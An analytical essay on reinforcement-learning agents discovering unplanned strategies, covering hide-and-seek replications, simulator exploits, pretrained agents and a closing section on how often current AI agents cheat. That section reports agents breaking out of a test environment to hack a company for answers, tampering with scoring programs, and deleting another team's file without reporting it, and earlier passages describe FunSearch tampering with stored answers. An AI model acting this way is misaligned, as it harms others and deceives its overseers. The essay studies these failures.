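The experiment supports the idea that ramp use emerged slowly because a seeker has to complete several steps before it gets any benefit. When training starts near the end of this sequence, the seeker can learn the last steps first and then work backwards. The poor results from random starting positions suggest that discovering the sequence is a large part of the difficulty.

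Chen, Zhang and colleagues also trained teams on a version of OpenAI's lock-and-return test, in which the agents had to lock every box and return to where they started. Two agents with two boxes succeeded 97.3% of the time after 180 million steps, while the competing methods averaged 5% or less. The agents received a reward for locking all the boxes, so the result shows that they can learn to lock boxes efficiently, but not that they would do so without an explicit reward.

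### Four stages in a smaller arena

The closest reproduction is by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*. They trained two hiders against one seeker in a version of the quadrant with one box and one ramp. The rewards again depended only on whether the seeker could see the hiders. The agents progressed from running and chasing to fort building, then ramp use, then ramp defence.

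A new curriculum method called SACL reached the end of the fourth hide-and-seek stage in half as many steps as ordinary self-play. Ordinary self-play also got there, using a multi-agent version of the algorithm that OpenAI had used, so the first four stages don't depend on OpenAI's own training system or on the new curriculum.

SACL saves situations from earlier games and starts 70% of new episodes from one of them. It favours situations from which the agents still have something to learn, according to the weight

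weight = α × (average change in predicted reward)² + variance of the predictions

α is a setting, equal to 1 in hide-and-seek. The first term is large when training has recently changed what the value functions predict for that situation, and the second when the value functions disagree about it. The other 30% of episodes start normally, so the agents still practise the whole game.

To see why this helps, suppose a player is rewarded only for winning ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors in a row. A player who chooses at random succeeds on average once in 59,049 attempts (3 to the power 10). If training starts from the last round and moves back one round at a time, the experience needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of exponentially. In hide-and-seek, SACL often started episodes with the hiders already inside the room while they were learning to build forts, and often placed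 the seeker close to the wall during the ramp stage.

Chen, Xu and colleagues used turning points in the hiders' average reward to identify when each stage occurred. The reward fell to about −20 during chasing, rose to about 30 with fort building, dipped to about 25 when the seeker learned to use the ramp, and reached about 40 with ramp defence. The small dip suggests that the ramp helped the seeker much less than the fort had helped the hiders. The researchers also published a trace of an episode from each stage.

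This arena is much simpler than the original. An episode lasts 80 steps instead of 240, and every agent can see the full state of the game, including things behind walls. The last two stages are also unlikely to appear, because the hiders use the only box to block the door, which leaves the seeker no loose box to surf on.

Neither study is fully independent of OpenAI's. Yi Wu co-wrote the original hide-and-seek paper and both later ones, and according to the VACL paper, early discussions at OpenAI inspired some of its first ideas. But the later studies used different training methods and far smaller problems, so they are more than reruns of the original experiment.

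### Flying agents and designed rewards

*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) has no authors from the OpenAI team, but its version of the game differs much more from the original. Its agents could fly, so the researchers left out ramps and gave the rooms windows and doors that hiders could block with movable props. The hiders trained on four levels of increasing difficulty.

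The agents learned to chase and to block doors. But the hiders received a reward for closing a door or window, as well as for staying hidden, so the experiment can't test whether fort building emerges from hide-and-seek alone.

Kamal and colleagues also count ramp use as reproduced, because the seekers learned to fly up or down to get through windows. Flying through a window uses no object, so it isn't tool use.

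A later study reports that its hiders learned to shelter after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original. But the original figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, which amount to 6 billion steps. Even the corrected figures don't fairly measure progress, because the later hiders started on an easier level and had a more direct reward.

In a separate comparison, after 3.3 million steps, hiders trained without the four levels had learned only to run away. This doesn't show that they needed the levels, because OpenAI's agents learned to build forts without such a sequence, though only after almost 2,000 times as much experience.

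### Faster simulators

The original experiment is hard to repeat largely because it requires simulating billions of steps. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt hide-and-seek in Madrona, a system that runs thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. With three hiders and two seekers, it simulated 1.9 million steps per second on one consumer graphics card. OpenAI's released simulator ran about 6,900 steps per second on a 32-thread desktop processor.

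From these speeds, Shacklett and colleagues estimate that one card could complete the 115 billion steps needed for all the stages in about 1.5 days. (They refer to seven stages, although the original paper reports six.) Simulation alone would take about 17 hours. Preliminary training runs suggested that simulation takes up only 54% of the total time, which would make the total about 31 hours, close to their estimate.

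They also estimate that fort building and ramp use would first appear in under four hours. In the original experiment, ramp use appeared after about 100 million episodes, or 24 billion steps. Madrona could simulate that many steps in 3.5 hours, but if simulation again took 54% of the training time, training would take about 6.5 hours.

These are projections from the simulator's speed, not results from agents that went through the stages. Madrona handles physics differently from the original simulator. The difference might matter little for blocking a doorway, but box surfing depends on exactly how the simulator moves an agent that is holding the box beneath it. Agents trained in Madrona might therefore go through different late stages even if the rules are the same.

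Some hide-and-seek papers address other problems. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) studied a simpler game that agents played from images. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) introduced a simulator for teams that search for targets. It runs at more than 33 million steps per second with a single agent. Three standard algorithms learned cooperative policies in it, but this tests search and cooperation, not whether agents invent uses for boxes and ramps.

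| Work | Main changes from the original game | Behaviours or stages obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | One seeker, a hider with a fixed policy, reward for entering the room, easy starting positions | Ramp use |
| Chen, Xu and colleagues | Small arena, one box and one ramp, agents see everything | First four stages, with and without the new curriculum |
| Kamal and colleagues | Flying agents, no ramps, reward for closing doors and windows, four levels | Chasing and door blocking |
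| Shacklett and colleagues | New simulator with different physics | Projected training times only |

### What it would take to rerun XLand

To repeat DeepMind's experiment, an outside team would need, besides XLand's rules, the programs that generate worlds and games, the system that selects tasks, and a way to train successive generations of agents. Each agent used eight TPUs, Google's chips for training neural networks, and processed about 50,000 steps per second. At that speed, the 200 billion steps that DeepMind reports for an agent in the last generation would take about 46 days. DeepMind trained populations of agents in parallel, which would multiply the computing needed.

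To reproduce the published scores, the team would also need some of DeepMind's trained agents, because the co-players in the test tasks included agents from earlier phases of the project. The normalised scores depend on DeepMind's agents too, so an agent's score could change if another laboratory supplied the agents it was compared with.

AdA doesn't provide an independent check, because it also came from DeepMind and trained in a redesigned XLand.

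Reproducing a single behaviour would be easier than reproducing the scores. A team could train agents on other worlds, then put them in one with a ledge, some loose slabs and no ramp, and count how often they got up the ledge. It wouldn't need DeepMind's agents, but its own would have to move around and handle objects well enough to try.

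## What do the unexpected strategies show about unplanned capabilities?

According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's researchers had predicted that the hide-and-seek agents would chase, hide and build forts, and none of the first four stages surprised them. They expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. But the seekers then began riding boxes to the hiders' shelter. Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, quotes lead researcher Bowen Baker as saying that this box surfing was probably what surprised the team most.

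Some of the surprises depended on errors in the simulator. Others followed from rules that the designers had written without seeing where they led.

### Exploits in the arena

OpenAI's announcement included a section on surprising behaviours, and the technology news site Packt Hub summarised four of them. They included box surfing and the hiders' early trick of running away for good behind a wall. Packt Hub mentions a box instead of a wall and says hiders ran away only in rare cases, whereas Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders always won. Both accounts could be right if they describe different versions of the game.

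The hiders also learned to get rid of ramps. Dharna and colleagues describe a hider pushing a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall. This is a better defence than locking the ramp, because seekers can't climb a ramp that is outside the arena.

Seekers had their own ramp exploit, which let them launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

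Baker and colleagues present box surfing both as one of the six stages they offer as evidence of growing skill and as the first item in their list of small inaccuracies that agents exploited. OpenAI prevented agents from running away, which had halted the contest, but left box surfing in the game, where it gave the hiders a new problem they could solve.

### Trapping the seekers

The clearest surprise that did not depend on a physics error came from the game in which hiders had to protect food. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pellets over a central square covering about 44% of the arena floor. Each pellet a seeker collected gave every seeker 3 points and took 3 from every hider, so up to 150 points were at stake for each agent. Agents scored no points for seeing or hiding.

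There were three hiders, two seekers and seven elongated boxes. Only the hiders could move for the first 100 of the 200 steps, and they couldn't move for the last 60, so whatever they built had to hold without their help while the seekers went after the food.

The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around as much food as possible, but they trapped the seekers instead. Two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner while the third followed at a distance. The third then quickly fetched a box to close the trap, leaving the other two a way out. Sometimes the hiders used two boxes to make the trap more secure. Baker and colleagues write that this behaviour was "completely surprising to us".

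The trap won partly because the food was hard to wall off. The perimeter of the food square was 4 × ⅔, or about 2.7 times the length of one side of the arena. In the earlier game with moving food, three hiders with eight boxes had ignored a square whose perimeter was only as long as one side of the arena. In the food-protection game, they had one box fewer and a much longer perimeter to enclose. A trap in a corner needs barriers on only two sides because the arena's walls close off the other two, and if it holds, it protects all 50 pellets.

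A designer who had done this calculation might have predicted that the large fort would fail. To predict the trap, a designer would have had to notice that hiders could still push the seekers during the freeze, which was meant to give the hiders time to build.

The details of the trap depended on the penalty for standing near the outer walls. When the researchers removed this penalty, one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers, presumably because it was no longer penalized for standing in the corner.

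### 270 million games with nothing new

No new strategy appeared in the roughly 270 million games between ramp defence and box surfing, which is about 69 hours of training at the speed of OpenAI's default setup. If the team had stopped after 220 million games, twice as many as ramp defence took to appear, it would have reported four stages, all of them expected.

A simple model shows how little a quiet stretch proves. Suppose that seekers have the same small chance of discovering surfing in every game, and that the discovery takes 270 million games on average. The chance of seeing nothing new in n million games is then

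e^(−n/270)

For n = 110, this is about 67%. So even if the agents will eventually make a discovery, they usually won't make it within a further period as long as all their previous training. The real chance wasn't constant, because the agents kept changing, and one gap is too little evidence to estimate the next. But the researchers had no better basis for concluding that learning had ended.

A rising score can mislead as well. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about agents trained to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Their rewards went up because they had learned to run out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over and fought for them. The researchers thought the agents were learning to defeat other teams until they looked at what the agents were doing.

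OpenAI did not foresee surfing, but it could have. The designers had written the rules of movement and grabbing that surfing depends on, so someone could have put an agent on top of a box, made it grab the box and told it to move. But it is hard to know which of many odd situations to try, and an agent standing on the object it is holding is not an obvious one.

Such a test can show what the environment allows, but not what agents will learn or how long they will take to learn it. For example, forcing a ramp through the wall was possible, but it never became one of the six stages.

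### Is the growth open-ended?

Baker and colleagues suggest that self-play in a sufficiently complex world could lead to open-ended growth in complexity. The agents' later strategies build on earlier skills such as dragging, climbing and locking, which gives this some support. Danny Lange, a vice president at the game technology company Unity who wasn't involved in the project, told Quanta Magazine that nothing prevented the agents' tool use from becoming more and more complex, and wondered whether agents like these would invent a ladder.

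The hide-and-seek agents couldn't have built a tool from parts, because they had no action for fastening objects together. Baker and colleagues concede that the space of strategies is "inherently bounded" and that agents probably won't get past the sixth stage unless someone extends the game. The computer scientist Wojciech Jaśkowski doubted the importance of the result because self-play had already produced new strategies in Dota and StarCraft, and he saw no groundbreaking methods in hide-and-seek.

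Agents with a limited set of actions can still surprise people, however. People had played Go for thousands of years when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against Lee Sedol in 2016. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalled that players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake.

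The person who writes a simulator may not know its limits. Mario Krenn told Dharna and colleagues about a program that designed quantum optics experiments out of standard laboratory parts. Krenn had supplied the parts and thought they could produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement (a link between the states of particles). A week later, the program had found a design with ten. It had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, unknown to Krenn, that leaves it uncertain which of two crystals the photons came from. Physicists then extended the idea to many other experiments.

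Krenn's discovery and box surfing differ mostly in what people think of the result. Dharna and colleagues write that optimisation "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". FunSearch, a DeepMind system that uses a language model to write and revise programs, produced both. One of its programs led to the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound for the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a grid without any three lying on a line. At other times, FunSearch found where the computer stored the correct answer and tampered with it to make the task easier.

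Open-ended growth, limits set by the available actions and a search for flaws could all have played a part in hide-and-seek, but they lead to different predictions. If competition drives the growth, new kinds of object should lead to new stages. If the available actions are the main limit, new objects will soon stop helping, and agents will need new actions, such as a way to join things together. If the late stages came from a flaw, correcting it should remove them.

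The last prediction weakens the case for open-ended growth. Surfing depends on unrealistic physics, and surf defence is only a response to surfing. Without that flaw, the reported contest has four stages, all of which the designers had foreseen. Seekers might have found another way into the shelter if surfing had been impossible. OpenAI could have tested this by making agents push against the ground to move, then training them for another few hundred million games. The trap in the food-protection game is better evidence that competition can surprise designers when the physics is sound, although it was a single new strategy, not a series.

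### Pretrained agents in the same game

The 2019 agents began with random networks, whereas the pretrained agents in *AgentGarten*, a technical report from October 2026, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the report's version of the game, the hider arranged the scene before the seeker took its turn.

These agents had a harder task in one respect, because they received only first-person video rather than exact positions. A neural network generated the video from the geometry of the scene. The agents acted by writing short Python programs.

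The hiders and seekers learned by taking notes. After each round of five games, each side reviewed its programs and the images it had seen, worked out what had gone wrong, and wrote short files of advice, which could include code. These files formed its playbook for the next round. The playbooks started empty. By round 4, hiders were building shelters out of panels, and by round 10, seekers were using a ramp to cross walls. One seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short of the wall, moved the ramp closer and tried again.

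That is at most 20 games for shelters and 50 for ramps, compared with about 25 million and 100 million in OpenAI's experiment. The report's summary calls this a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but its main text cautions that the numbers don't give a direct ratio of efficiency, because GPT-6 Astra already knew about objects, tools and geometry. For example, it already knew that a ramp helps someone get over a wall, but it had to learn how to put one in the right place using video and short programs.

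OpenAI's experiment is famous, so GPT-6 Astra's training data may well have included descriptions of it. The two sets of numbers also measure different things. The newer ones show when a behaviour had appeared in one series of games, while OpenAI's show roughly when it had become common enough to show up in training. In the 2019 experiment, agents probably built a fort by chance long before the 25 millionth game.

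It isn't even certain that the playbooks were necessary. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra, with no notes at all, builds a shelter in 10% of games and uses a ramp successfully in 3%. The chance of seeing each behaviour at least once would be:

a shelter within 20 games: 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

a ramp crossing within 50 games: 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78%

An agent that learned nothing could therefore have reached both milestones. The researchers could have tested this by running the same number of games with an empty playbook in every round.

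They also tried the method in four other worlds, playing one episode per round:

| World | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a dog engaged | Score | 13 | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| Two cars swapping ends of a one-lane bridge | Seconds needed | 71 | 68 | 45 | 41 |
| Two dogs herding four sheep | Score out of 100 | 60 | 90.1 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| Moving rocks with a wheel loader | Score out of 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 90.9 |

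All four worlds had a better result in the last round than in the first. If the notes made no difference and each world was equally likely to end better or worse than it began, this would happen about 6% of the time (½⁴). So the notes probably helped, but the loader's score of 0 in round 2 shows how much a single episode can vary.

Prior knowledge probably explains most of the difference in speed between the two hide-and-seek experiments. Prior knowledge would help less with box surfing, which wouldn't work outside a simulator. *AgentGarten* reports shelters and ramps, which people use too, but no surfing. A game with deliberately strange physics would better test whether pretrained agents can discover strategies they couldn't have read about.

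In 2019, Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether work like OpenAI's aimed to train agents for one particular niche or to give them the ability of humans and higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. OpenAI's agents mastered a niche. The *AgentGarten* agents came closer to solving problems on the spot, but much of that ability came from pretraining, not competition.

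### Adding a skill or bringing it out

A similar question about prior knowledge divided researchers in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*. The paper described R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked solutions. The reward depended on whether its answers were correct and in the right format. During training, R1-Zero began to reconsider its earlier steps. DeepSeek presented this behavior as emergent because nobody had programmed or directly rewarded it.

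*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) then reported that the base model DeepSeek had started from already produced such passages before any reinforcement learning. On this account, training made an existing behavior more common.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when both had many. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). Reinforcement learning could raise that 1% to 60% without enabling the model to solve any problem it couldn't solve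 before.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence. It trained a model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, and the model solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Results from short training runs may therefore understate what reinforcement learning can add, just as surfing would not have appeared in a shorter run of hide-and-seek.

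Hide-and-seek avoids much of this difficulty because its agents started from random networks and had no earlier knowledge of forts for training to bring out. The designers still supplied the objects and actions, but the agents must have learned to combine them during training. This makes the 2019 experiment a clearer case of reinforcement learning creating a behaviour than R1-Zero or *AgentGarten*, even though its agents were far less capable.

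### How often do current agents exploit their tasks?

Exploits now also happen outside simulated arenas. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

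One incident can't show how common such behaviour is. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

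OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of building a capable agent. The tracker doesn't show which differences in training or design account for the gap. Small differences near the top may also be due to chance. For example, a rate of 0.8% in 125 runs would be a single case of cheating, and the true rate could easily be several times higher. Because these are test scenarios, agents may cheat more or less often in everyday use.

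Gray Swan's categories are broad, but an exploit counts towards the total only if someone recognises it. The StarCraft agents' exploit looked like success at first. A current agent could pass a test with an equally unfamiliar shortcut that also looks like success, and its measured rate of cheating would then be too low.
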